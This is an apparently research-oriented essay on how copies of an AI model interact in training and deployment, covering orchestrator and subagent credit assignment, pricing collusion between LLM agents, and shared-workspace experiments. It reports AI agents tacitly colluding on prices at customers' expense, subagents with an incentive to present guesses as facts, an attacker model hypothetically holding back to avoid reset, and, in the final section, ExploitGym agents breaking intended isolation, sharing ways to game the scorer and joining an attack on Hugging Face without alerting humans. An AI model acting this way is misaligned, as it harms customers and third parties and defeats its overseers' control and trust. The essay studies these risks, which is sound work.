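Capture the flag meets all three conditions within a game. The channel between games is much weaker, because each game uses a newly drawn map and ratings account for opponents' strength. An agent therefore gains little by arranging easier games for its successors.

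Related agents could benefit from losing to one another. If six of the 30 agents are recent copies of the same agent, five of them could deliberately lose to the sixth. If each of the five drops 20 rating points and the sixth gains 100, the sixth passes the 74-point threshold against rivals that started level with it, while the other five stay within 74 points of those rivals. The lineage can then spread even though its average rating hasn't risen. The agents would have to recognise their relatives from the images on the screen, and Jaderberg and colleagues report no sign of this.

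### One copying step against 1,400 updates

Even if an outer loop favours a sacrifice, gradient updates can push against it far more often. In capture the flag, each agent updated its weights every 3,200 steps (32 sequences of 100). A game lasts 4,500 steps, so the 1,000-game wait between rounds of copying and random changes leaves time for about 1,400 updates. Over the full two billion steps, an agent had about 625,000 updates and at most about 450 of those rounds.

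A copying step can have a much larger effect than a single update because it replaces all of an agent's weights at once. Suppose 15 agents help a teammate 60% of the time and the other 15 help 40% of the time. If the outer loop replaces three of the less helpful agents with copies of more helpful ones, the average rises from 50% to 52%. If each of 1,400 updates then lowers the average by 0.001 percentage points, the total loss is 1.4 points, and the average still ends above 50%. At 0.002 points per update, the loss is 2.8 points, and the average ends below 50%.

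Selection also reduces the differences between agents that it depends on. Once every agent helps equally often, copying one over another doesn't increase helping until further training or random changes make them differ again. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as one limitation of their method.

However, this comparison understates the outer loop's influence in capture the flag, because the outer loop can change the internal rewards that the updates follow. If it spreads a higher weight on a teammate's captures through the population, the next 1,400 updates will push agents to help with captures more than before. Selection can therefore make a teammate's success count for more in an agent's episode, and the gradient updates then produce most of the change in behavior.

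AlphaStar's learners each produced about 75 frozen copies, or one every 14 hours on average. These copies changed what the learners trained against, but they never replaced a learner, so no selection among the league's members competed with the gradient updates.

### Leagues of language models

The 2025 self-play experiments on language models resemble AlphaStar's league more than the capture-the-flag population. Piche and colleagues mix frozen older copies into training, much as AlphaStar's main agents do. Weis and colleagues (2026) use a varied pool of opponents to similar effect, though with small sequence models. Successful learners don't overwrite unsuccessful ones in either case, so the training doesn't select for sacrifices on behalf of a lineage.

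The proposer in *Absolute Zero* has a role like an exploiter's, because it is rewarded for the solver's failures in order to make the solver better. Unlike an exploiter, it shares weights with the agent it challenges, so improvements in one role can carry over to the other. The proposer also needs a restriction to keep it from setting impossible tasks, whereas the rules of StarCraft already prevent an exploiter from doing so.

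A developer could build a fuller league by training one language model to write secure code and others to find ways of breaking it. AlphaStar's reset rule would then be riskier than it was in StarCraft, since a language model might learn from its instructions or training data that success leads to a reset. If an attacker had acquired a goal that extends beyond the current task, it might deliberately find fewer flaws to avoid being reset. Resetting the attackers on a fixed schedule would remove that reason to hold back.

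## An orchestrator and its subagents

An orchestrator can hand out parts of a task to other instances, called subagents, and combine their reports into an answer. Often a developer can check only this final answer, so there is no obvious way to score each subagent's part. One system from 2026 handles this by not training the subagents, while another from the same year trains every instance on the final answer.

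### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its "agent swarm", the orchestrator decides whether to create subagents, how many, and what each should do. During training, the subagents are frozen copies from earlier checkpoints. Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the subagents' reports as observations, like the results of a web search.

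The Kimi Team gives two reasons for this. Some subagents may fail when the final answer is correct or succeed when it is wrong, so training them on the result would often reward or punish the wrong instance. Training all the instances together can also be unstable.

The orchestrator's reward is

λ₁ × (bonus for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (task result)

The first bonus is meant to counter what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which an orchestrator gets stuck doing everything itself. On its own, this bonus would encourage the orchestrator to create subagents for no purpose, so the second bonus rewards finished subtasks. An orchestrator could still earn both by handing out trivial subtasks, so the Kimi Team reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. While λ₂ is positive, a subagent's success raises the orchestrator's reward even if it adds nothing to the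 answer, but once λ₂ is zero, that success raises the reward only if it improves the task result.

*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also trains a supervisor over frozen subagents that start from the same base model. Besides the outcome reward, it rewards the supervisor for calling the right subagents, which improved both the calls and the final accuracy. This additional reward is harder to earn with pointless delegation, but the developer has to know which calls are right.

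Kimi K2.5's training also limits how long a run can take, measured in "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose there are twelve documents to read, each takes four steps, and the orchestrator needs one step to delegate the work. The job takes 49 critical steps with one subagent, 17 with three that share the work equally, and 5 with twelve. Adding a thirteenth subagent with nothing to do leaves the count at 5, so the limit neither encourages nor discourages idle subagents.

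The swarm did better than a single agent on all three tests that the Kimi Team used for the comparison.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (large tables of facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| The Kimi Team's own swarm tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. On BrowseComp, a single agent that discarded its history whenever its context filled up scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may therefore come from having more total context, since each subagent has its own.

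### WideSeek-R1 trains every instance on the answer

In *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play both the lead agent, their term for the orchestrator, and its subagents. The lead agent can only delegate, to at most ten subagents at a time. The subagents search the web and read pages. Most of the reward is the final table's item F1, which combines the share of submitted cells that are correct with the share of required cells that the system found.

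For each question, the system makes several separate runs and computes one advantage per run, as GRPO does. With few exceptions, every token that any instance wrote during a run gets that run's advantage. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, the objective is

average over runs [ average over instances in the run [ average over the instance's tokens [ ρ × advantage of the run ] ] ]

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The lead and its subagents share one reward, so they belong to one episode in Redwood Research's sense.

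The middle average limits the influence of runs with many subagents. Without it, a run with a lead and nine subagents would count five times as much as a run with a lead and one subagent. Xu and colleagues say that averaging over instances also reduces how often the lead keeps creating subagents without improving the answer, which is a common failure.

However, the average doesn't penalize the lead for a useless subagent, because the reward is the same if the answer is equally good without that subagent. The average also weakens the lead's training signal in large runs. The lead has half the weight in a run with one subagent and a tenth in a run with nine, so if both runs fail equally badly, training discourages the larger plan only a fifth as strongly.

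On WideSearch, the trained system reached an item F1 of 40.0%, close to the 41.3% of DeepSeek-R1, a model with about 170 times as many parameters that worked as a single agent. The comparisons with its own base model say more about what the training did:

| | Single agent | Lead and subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Trained | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Training raised the single agent's score by 8.0 points and the team's by 8.8. Adding subagents raised the score by 11.1 points before training and 11.9 after. Most of the improvement from training could therefore come from better searching, which helps a model whether or not it works with copies of itself. The team also took an average of 91 turns per question, compared with 7 for the trained single agent.

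There is some evidence that the instances also learned to work together. When the teams grew to ten subagents, the trained team's score kept rising but the untrained team's score fell, probably because its lead couldn't reconcile the subagents' conflicting reports.

Xu and colleagues also tested the trained model in one role with the untrained model in the other. Both combinations improved item F1 by about the same amount, and using the trained model in both roles worked best. Trained subagents helped more than a trained lead in getting entire rows right. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two roles have to be trained together, but this doesn't follow, because the trained model had practised both roles in every case and the test didn't measure the effect of training on one role alone.

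### What happens when the frozen subagents change

Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, also train one model as both planner and worker, and they derive which actions the final reward should apply to. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of everything the planner wrote, everything the workers wrote and everything the search tools returned. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so its gradient is

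∇ log P(run) = Σ ∇ log π(planner's actions) + Σ ∇ log π(workers' actions)

The search results drop out of the expression because the model's weights don't determine what a tool returns for a given query. Multiplying the expression by the final reward gives the policy gradient. So when one model plays both roles, crediting the workers with the final answer is exactly what the gradient of the expected score requires. In the giving game, the total derivative likewise matched the team return.

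Their method, MATPO, scored higher than a single agent trained with GRPO on three tests of web research. Its largest lead was 42.6% to 32.2%. This comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having workers.

In Kimi K2.5, the workers' term also drops out, because the orchestrator's current weights don't control the frozen subagents. Leaving it out is correct as long as the subagents stay the same, but the Kimi Team starts with small subagents to save computing power and later switches to larger ones. In the final tests, the subagents are based on K2.5 itself.

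When a newer checkpoint of the orchestrator becomes the subagent, the new subagent has all the changes training has made since the previous checkpoint. Some of these changes made the model a better orchestrator, but the updates did not take into account their effect on a subagent's work. For example, a model that has learned to delegate might become less persistent when it has to do a search itself. Other training on single-agent tasks could prevent this, but replacing the subagents more often would not, because the updates would still leave out what the subagents wrote.

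The orchestrator may also have learned habits that suited the old subagents. Suppose the old subagents answered yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and the orchestrator learned to ask three of them and go with the majority. If their errors were independent, this raised accuracy to about 90%. With new subagents that are right 98% of the time, the same habit adds less than two points for three times the work. Further training could remove the habit, but the critical-step limit hardly discourages it, since the three subagents work in parallel.

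Replacing the subagents doesn't give the orchestrator a reason to influence its successors, because its return ends with the run, as an AlphaStar exploiter's return ended with the game. This changes if the developer tries several checkpoints as subagents and keeps the one that makes the swarm perform best. That choice is an outer loop that, unlike the gradient updates, selects for weights that make good subagents.

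### A useful, an idle and a harmful subagent

Suppose a lead agent asks three subagents to fill in parts of a table. Without their help, the table would score 0.4. A useful subagent adds 0.2, an idle one adds nothing, and a harmful one reports wrong figures and lowers the score by 0.1. A run with one of each scores 0.5.

Suppose also that each subagent is useful half the time, idle a quarter of the time and harmful a quarter of the time, independently of the others. The average run then scores 0.625, so this run is 0.125 below average. The table shows each instance's advantage before we divide by the standard deviation and average over instances.

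| Instance | WideSeek-R1, this run | WideSeek-R1, average over many runs | Kimi K2.5, this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent or orchestrator | −0.125 | Depends on its plan | −0.125 |
| Useful subagent | −0.125 | +0.125 | Not trained |
| Idle subagent | −0.125 | −0.075 | Not trained |
| Harmful subagent | −0.125 | −0.175 | Not trained |

In this run, WideSeek-R1's method discourages the useful subagent as much as the harmful one. Over many runs it reinforces only useful behaviour, because runs with a useful subagent score higher on average. But the signal is noisy, since a useful subagent has a negative advantage in the quarter of its runs where neither of the other two is useful. Similarly, an idle or harmful subagent has a positive advantage in the quarter of its runs where both of the others are useful.

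Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared reward can't distinguish a bad plan from bad execution. To avoid rewarding failed subagents, they exclude from training any instance that ran over its limit on turns or context, provided the final answer has a valid format. Without this rule, a subagent that never finished could get credit because the lead found the right answer without it. But the rule also spares such a subagent from a penalty when the answer is poor. The rule shows that Xu and colleagues took free-riding seriously, but it doesn't show how often it happened.

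The rule doesn't catch a subagent that returns an empty report on time. Averaging over many runs discourages this only if the subagent's work would have improved the answer. If the lead has asked two subagents for the same fact and one finds it, the other can skip the work without lowering the reward. In that case, it is better to teach the lead not to ask twice, for example with counterfactual edits like COLLATOR's.

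In Kimi K2.5, only the orchestrator can adapt. It can learn to stop assigning the kind of subtask its subagents idle on, and to check the figures they tend to get wrong. Early in training, a harmful subagent might even earn the orchestrator a bonus, if complete but wrong reports count toward the share of finished subtasks.

An orchestrator that notices a mistake doesn't necessarily act on it. Mo and colleagues describe cases where the planner saw that something was wrong with a worker's report, then dropped its objection and continued the search in the wrong direction. They suspect this happened because the report reached the planner as a user message, and language models tend to go along with what users say.

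### Giving up a subtask to improve the answer

Subagents in WideSeek-R1 have no separate reward for completing their subtasks. If abandoning a subtask improves the final answer, training favours abandoning it. Suppose the lead asks a subagent for the founding dates of ten companies, and the subagent discovers that three don't belong in the table. Reporting this instead of finding all ten dates leaves the subtask unfinished but could raise the table's score.

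A shared reward gives the subagent a reason to serve the whole task, but it can make this choice only if it knows what the table is for. In WideSeek-R1, the subagent receives the lead's instructions but not the user's original question. MATPO adds the original question to the worker's instructions, and Mo and colleagues report that this improved results substantially.

Kimi K2.5's subagents are frozen while the orchestrator trains, so they don't learn from that training whether to favor their subtask or the final answer when the two conflict. They rely instead on their earlier training, which probably rewarded them for completing the task they were given.

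Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, chose a compromise. Their method, M-GRPO, trains a main agent and a subagent with separate weights. A subagent's report earns nothing if its format is invalid. Otherwise its reward is

0.1 × (valid format) + 0.4 × (main agent's answer is correct) + 0.5 × (quality of the subtask)

where a language model judges the quality. According to Hong and colleagues, too much weight on the final answer makes the signal noisy, because the main agent can fail after the subagent has done good work. Too much weight on quality leads subagents to produce work that scores well but doesn't help.

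With these weights, a subagent benefits from sacrificing judged quality only if the chance of a correct final answer rises by more than 1.25 times the loss. If flagging the three wrong companies lowers the quality score by 0.2, the chance of a correct answer has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Under the shared reward in WideSeek-R1, the subagent would benefit from any improvement in the final score.

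The shared reward can also encourage subagents to conceal doubt. Adding a guess to a table raises its expected item F1 whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.4, a guess with a 20% chance breaks even. If a subagent is 30% sure of a date and knows that the lead leaves out anything marked as uncertain, it earns a higher expected reward by presenting the date as a fact than by admitting doubt. This is an inference from the scoring rule. A developer could remove the incentive by penalising wrong cells more heavily than empty ones. A judge of subtask quality could also help if it checks the evidence for each figure.

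### Agents that work only on the hard cases

One cause of the instability that worried the Kimi Team is a poor baseline. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when GRPO applies the same average and standard deviation to agents with different roles. Some agents work in every run and others only when a task is difficult, so their typical rewards differ.

Suppose a system attempts a question ten times and calls a search agent in only two of the attempts. One of those two fails and the other nine attempts succeed, so the average score is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

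| Baseline | Search agent's advantage after success | After failure | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten runs | +0.33 | −3 | 4.6 |
| Only the search agent's runs | +1 | −1 | 1 |

With the common baseline, a single failure changes the search agent's policy nine times as much as a success, mostly because the system calls it for hard cases. Feng and colleagues show that the typical squared size of an agent's update grows by roughly the factor

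(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in agent k's own steps, and μ and σ are those of the whole group. In the example this is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. The formula leaves out a correction that Feng and colleagues expect to be small.

Their remedy is to normalise each agent's advantages with its own average and standard deviation, much as *SPIRAL* keeps separate baselines for the two seats in a game. This removed most of the sudden jumps in the size of the updates and improved average results over ordinary GRPO by 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on search. Every agent's reward is still the shared final result, so the search agent's episode includes the same outcome as before. The remedy therefore doesn't distinguish a useful search agent from an idle one in the same run.

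A related problem is that a run can gain influence just because it used more subagents. To prevent this, WideSeek-R1 averages over instances, while M-GRPO adjusts every run to eight subagent reports, duplicating some at random if there are fewer and dropping some if there are more. Xu and colleagues found that letting subagents create their own subagents severely destabilised training, so they disabled it.

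### Does freezing the subagents reduce performance?

Hong and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly than the Kimi Team or Xu and colleagues did. The main agent and the subagent both started from the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. After an initial stage on easy questions, the researchers either kept training both agents or froze the subagent and trained only the main agent. They also trained a single agent that had the subagent's tools.

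Training both agents gave the best results on all three web-research tests at every stage of the comparison. In training, the team with a frozen subagent came second and the single agent last. Freezing the subagent avoided some difficult credit assignment but reduced performance, at least in this system.

This is only moderate evidence against freezing for a model like Kimi K2.5. The two agents had separate weights, so what one learned could not make the other worse at its role. The subagent also had its own quality score, a less noisy training signal than a shared final reward. The Kimi Team was training a far larger model with many subagents at once, so unstable training would have wasted much more computing power.

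A developer who freezes the subagents for stability could still train them separately on subtasks recorded from earlier runs, scoring each report. This would improve their searching without exposing them to the noise in the final answer. But it would reward them only for the report, so their training would give them no reason to abandon a subtask when the orchestrator had assigned the wrong one.

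## One model on both sides of a bargain or market

Unlike an orchestrator and its subagents, which work for the same user, two instances of one model in a deployed market may serve clients with opposing interests, such as a buyer and a seller. The instances usually receive no reward or update during deployment, so no credit weight applies. How one instance treats the other depends on what the model learned earlier and how that generalises. For example, a model trained to bargain for the sum of both sides' rewards might tell a copy its client's price limit, while one trained to bargain for its own return might keep the limit secret.

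Two copies of a model may go easy on each other for at least three reasons. They may reason alike, because the same weights tend to produce similar choices from similar information. The model may tend to cooperate with everyone. Or it may recognise the other agent as a copy and favour it, which is the only one of the three explanations that requires the model to know who it is dealing with.

### Agents that trade for people

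Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market, set up in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what to sell, what to look for and how to negotiate. The agents then haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each agent had a 50% chance of being the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

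Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12, but the clients didn't notice them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

One possible sign of leniency between copies is that Opus sellers charged other Opus agents an average of $18.63 but Haiku buyers $24.18. Favouritism could explain this gap, but so could Haiku's weaker bargaining or a difference in the items sold. Anthropic's price estimates use separate terms for the seller's model and the buyer's, so they don't show whether Opus conceded more to Opus than the buyer's skill would explain. Both models are also versions of Claude, which makes the mixed runs a weak control.

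Leniency between copies might not show up in average prices. If a seller asks $3 less and a buyer offers $3 more because they are copies, the agreed price doesn't change.

The agents sometimes recognized that they were dealing with another Claude. One employee had told her agent to buy itself a small gift, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, mentioning that it was Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Nobody tested whether a human buyer would have paid more.

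Clients' instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale once Anthropic accounted for those clients' higher asking prices. The model may have a habit of accommodating the other side that instructions don't override, or the sample may have been too small to detect a difference of a dollar or two.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found a habit that an observer could easily mistake for collusion. In their simulated market, assistants shop for up to 100 customers among 300 invented businesses, each with its own agent. The assistant's task is to find the cheapest purchase that includes everything the customer needs, and an incomplete purchase has no value.

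When assistants could choose between several proposals, they took the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and some never waited to compare. Every model tested behaved this way, so the same pattern between two copies of one model wouldn't by itself show that one was favouring the other. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes, not to conflicting incentives. They didn't set out to test whether it matters that the buyer and seller share a model.

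### Two copies set prices

Two sellers competing on price can both gain at their customers' expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two instances of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. In each period, the agents chose their prices simultaneously, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They could communicate only through prices, and were not told that the rival was a computer program, let alone the same model.

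Each unit costs the firm 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, and the formula for the second is the same with the prices swapped. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. The formula gives these profits for one period:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
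|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm can gain in a single period by changing its price alone. If B charges 1.92, A does best for one period by charging 1.66, which earns it an extra 7.2.

Suppose B responds with a price war, so that both charge 1.47 in the next period before returning to 1.92. A then loses 11.5, more than it gained. An agent that expects even one period of retaliation therefore does better to leave the price at 1.92. Each agent can see from past prices what the other tends to do, so they can reach this outcome without exchanging messages, and they don't have to be copies of each other.

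Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. In one version, they repeated that profit was the goal, and profits came close to the monopoly level. In the other, they noted that a lower price usually leads to more sales, and prices averaged about 1.69.

The agents also wrote plans for themselves, in which they sometimes warned against price wars. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had that agent choose its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. The effect is small, but it is causal evidence that fear of retaliation helps keep prices high.

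This behaviour persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was 27.2, a little over 40% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

### Separating the explanations

Three controls can help separate the explanations. A developer can pair the model with a different one, hide the rival's identity, or tell the model that it faces a copy when it doesn't.

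| Explanation | The rival runs a different model | The rival's identity is hidden | The model wrongly believes the rival is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reasoning | Less cooperation | No change | No change |
| Cooperative habit | Depends on both models' habits | No change | No change |
| Favouritism towards copies | Less cooperation, if the model can tell | Less cooperation | More cooperation |

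A model might deliberately reason that a copy will make the same choice it does. In the pricing example, it would then compare 33.8 with 22.3 and ignore the option of undercutting. This is similar reasoning, but it depends on knowing that the rival is a copy, so the controls would affect it just as they affect favouritism.

A game in which the copy moves first could separate the two. Once the model has seen the copy's move, it can no longer infer anything about that move from its own choice, but a model that favours copies would still have a reason to be generous. The game should last only one round, so that the model can't be generous in the hope of a later favour.

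Fish and colleagues hid the rival's identity in their experiments, and prices still rose. High prices therefore don't require favouritism, although it could contribute to them in other settings.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested mixed markets directly. Four firms competed under the same kind of demand formula, each run by one of four inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee tested eleven combinations, with 20 runs of each and 200 periods per run. The table gives the average share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms captured.

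| Models in the market | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% |
| Gemini only | 72% |
| DeepSeek only | 24% |
| GPT only | −15% |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

In most of GPT's runs, its firms' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so its negative figure doesn't mean that the firms competed hard.

Over all combinations, same-model markets captured 40% of the gap and mixed markets 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model did worse than the average same-model market, but the difference is not significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures. Markets that mixed Claude and Gemini captured more than markets with only one of the two. If shared weights were the main cause of collusion, mixing these models should have reduced it. Habits that differ from model to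 model fit the results better.

According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that, in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices, models from different companies colluded about as much as two instances of one model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences in model size don't prevent collusion either, because the larger model can set a high price and the smaller one can follow it.

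Similar reasoning does show up in the opening prices. In Lee's experiment, Gemini firms started at exactly 3.00 and Claude firms at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Copies can therefore choose the same price before observing each other.

Copies of a model may agree on a price that is bad for all of them. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the firms stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Copies share mistakes as well as good ideas, and none of the four firms had a rival whose different choice might have exposed the error.

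### Telling a model that it faces itself

The third control comes from *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), in which models played a 20-round public goods game. In each round, a player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 to each, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8.

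In the first two experiments, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Each model was told that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or, falsely, a model with its own name. It was also told to value the common good, told to maximise its own points, or given neither instruction.

The table lists the change in each model's contribution per round when it was shown its own name, in games where both players had the same instructions.

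| Model | Common good, first experiment | Own points, first experiment | Common good, second experiment | Own points, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

If the models simply favoured copies, every number should be positive. Instead, in the first experiment the name made players with selfish instructions more generous and those with cooperative instructions less so. (One passage in the paper describes selfish pairs as contributing less, but the table and the conclusions agree that they contributed more.)

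The second experiment changed the wording, did not remind the models of their opponent every round and did not ask for their reasoning. Most of the effect disappeared, and in selfish games it reversed for two models. The reminders may have partly caused the original effect, since Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on them and in one game counted seven.

Long and Teplica then had four real copies play together. The pot returned only 0.4 points to each player for every point contributed, so players lost more on each point they gave. Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when it was told the other players' name, the opposite of its behaviour in the two-player games. Qwen3 with selfish instructions also gave up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

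The name evidently affects the behavior of at least these 2025 models, but it isn't clear that this is because they recognize it as their own. In the experiments, no model was told that it faced a *different* named model, so any name might have had a similar effect. A model may also fail to connect its name with itself. In one explanation, Sonnet 4 took the name "Claude Sonnet 4" as a sign that it was playing another AI, without mentioning that the name was its own.

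### When cooperation fails a client

Cooperation between agents can serve both clients. If a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $70, any price in between leaves both better off than if their agents haggle until the deal collapses. Honesty helps further when there are several things to divide, as it did for the cooperative copies in Liao and colleagues' bargaining game. In the pricing example, both firms earn 33.8 instead of 22.3, but their customers pay about 31% more. Competition law may not help those customers because, as Lee notes, it generally requires an agreement.

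A client loses when only its agent cooperates. If B holds its price at 1.92 while A charges 1.66, B's client earns 20.2, less than it would earn in a price war. Fish and colleagues observed a milder form of this when they gave the two agents different instructions. The agent whose instructions favoured high prices charged more and earned less than its rival.

The same thing happened in Lee's mixed markets. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek firms it was paired with. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. A firm might reasonably object to an agent that so rarely defends its sales. The agents also left undercuts unanswered when facing other companies' models, so this looks like a habit rather than loyalty to copies.

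To show that an agent breached its duty by favouring a copy, an auditor would need evidence that the client did worse because of who was on the other side, and got nothing in return. A low price alone isn't enough. The best test would script the other side to make the same offers in the same words every time, and vary only whether the agent is told that it faces a copy, told that it faces a particular different model, or told nothing. If the agent accepts a worse price from the supposed copy, or reveals its client's limit only to the copy, better bargaining by the other side can't be the cause. Scripting one side also prevents the concessions of two lenient agents from cancelling out.

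An agent's bargaining should be judged by what its client wanted. One employee in Project Deal asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle, so a soft bargain was what he wanted. Another told his agent to negotiate hard and start low, so the same bargain would have gone against his instructions. Auditors can't rely on clients to report a poor bargain, because the employees with the weaker agent paid more, earned less and still rated their deals as fair.

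## Many instances in one workspace

Coders A and B in the opening example share a repository but have separate scores. Two cases from 2026 come close to that arrangement. In one, sixteen instances of Claude wrote a program together at a researcher's request. In the other, about 1,200 of the agents that OpenAI was testing separately worked together.

### Sixteen instances, one compiler

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which instances of Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. It had to be able to compile the core of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the instances produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build Linux, although on one type of processor it needed some help from an existing compiler.

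There was no orchestrator. Each instance was prompted to work on the whole problem, break it into small pieces, choose what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. Each instance worked on its own copy of the files and then merged its changes into the shared repository. Before starting a task, an instance claimed it by adding a small text file to the repository. If two instances claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one pick another.

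Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so an instance depended on what its predecessors had written down. In the opening example, training on A's own score would eliminate documentation that helps B. Here, however, the instructions required extensive documentation and progress notes as part of the task.

While the compiler was failing many unrelated tests, each instance could fix a different one, and all of them benefited. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen instances achieved no more than one would have.

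The instances had the same weights, prompt and files, so they tended to choose the same next step, and sharing a goal didn't help them divide the work. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest, so that different instances met different bugs. He also gave some instances special roles, such as removing duplicate code or improving the compiler's speed.

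Instances could also undo each other's progress. Late in the project, new features often broke parts that already worked, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop such changes from entering the repository.

He describes no individual scores and no training on the results. An instance lost nothing by helping another, since both were working on the same compiler. The project shows that copies with a common goal can coordinate through a shared record, but not whether one would give up its own success for another's.

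### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and scored each one on its own task.

An agent's score therefore didn't rise when another agent succeeded, but an agent could raise its score by using something another agent had discovered. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given those tasks could still pass if any agent found a general way to trick the scorer that they could all use.

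*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a service they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the test was scored.

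That leaves about 500 agents on the message board that didn't join, but many probably weren't active when the attack spread. Willingness is better measured among the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them joined, some perhaps only briefly, so no more than about 53 stayed out.

Few of the agents that stayed out seem to have refused on principle. Wijk and colleagues quote one that kept away because it considered the activity malicious, and another that limited what it did but continued to take part. They also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which did so. Nobody had asked these agents to monitor each other, and some saw no way to report anything, so this is only limited evidence about how a copy would behave as an appointed monitor.

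### Why they helped

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
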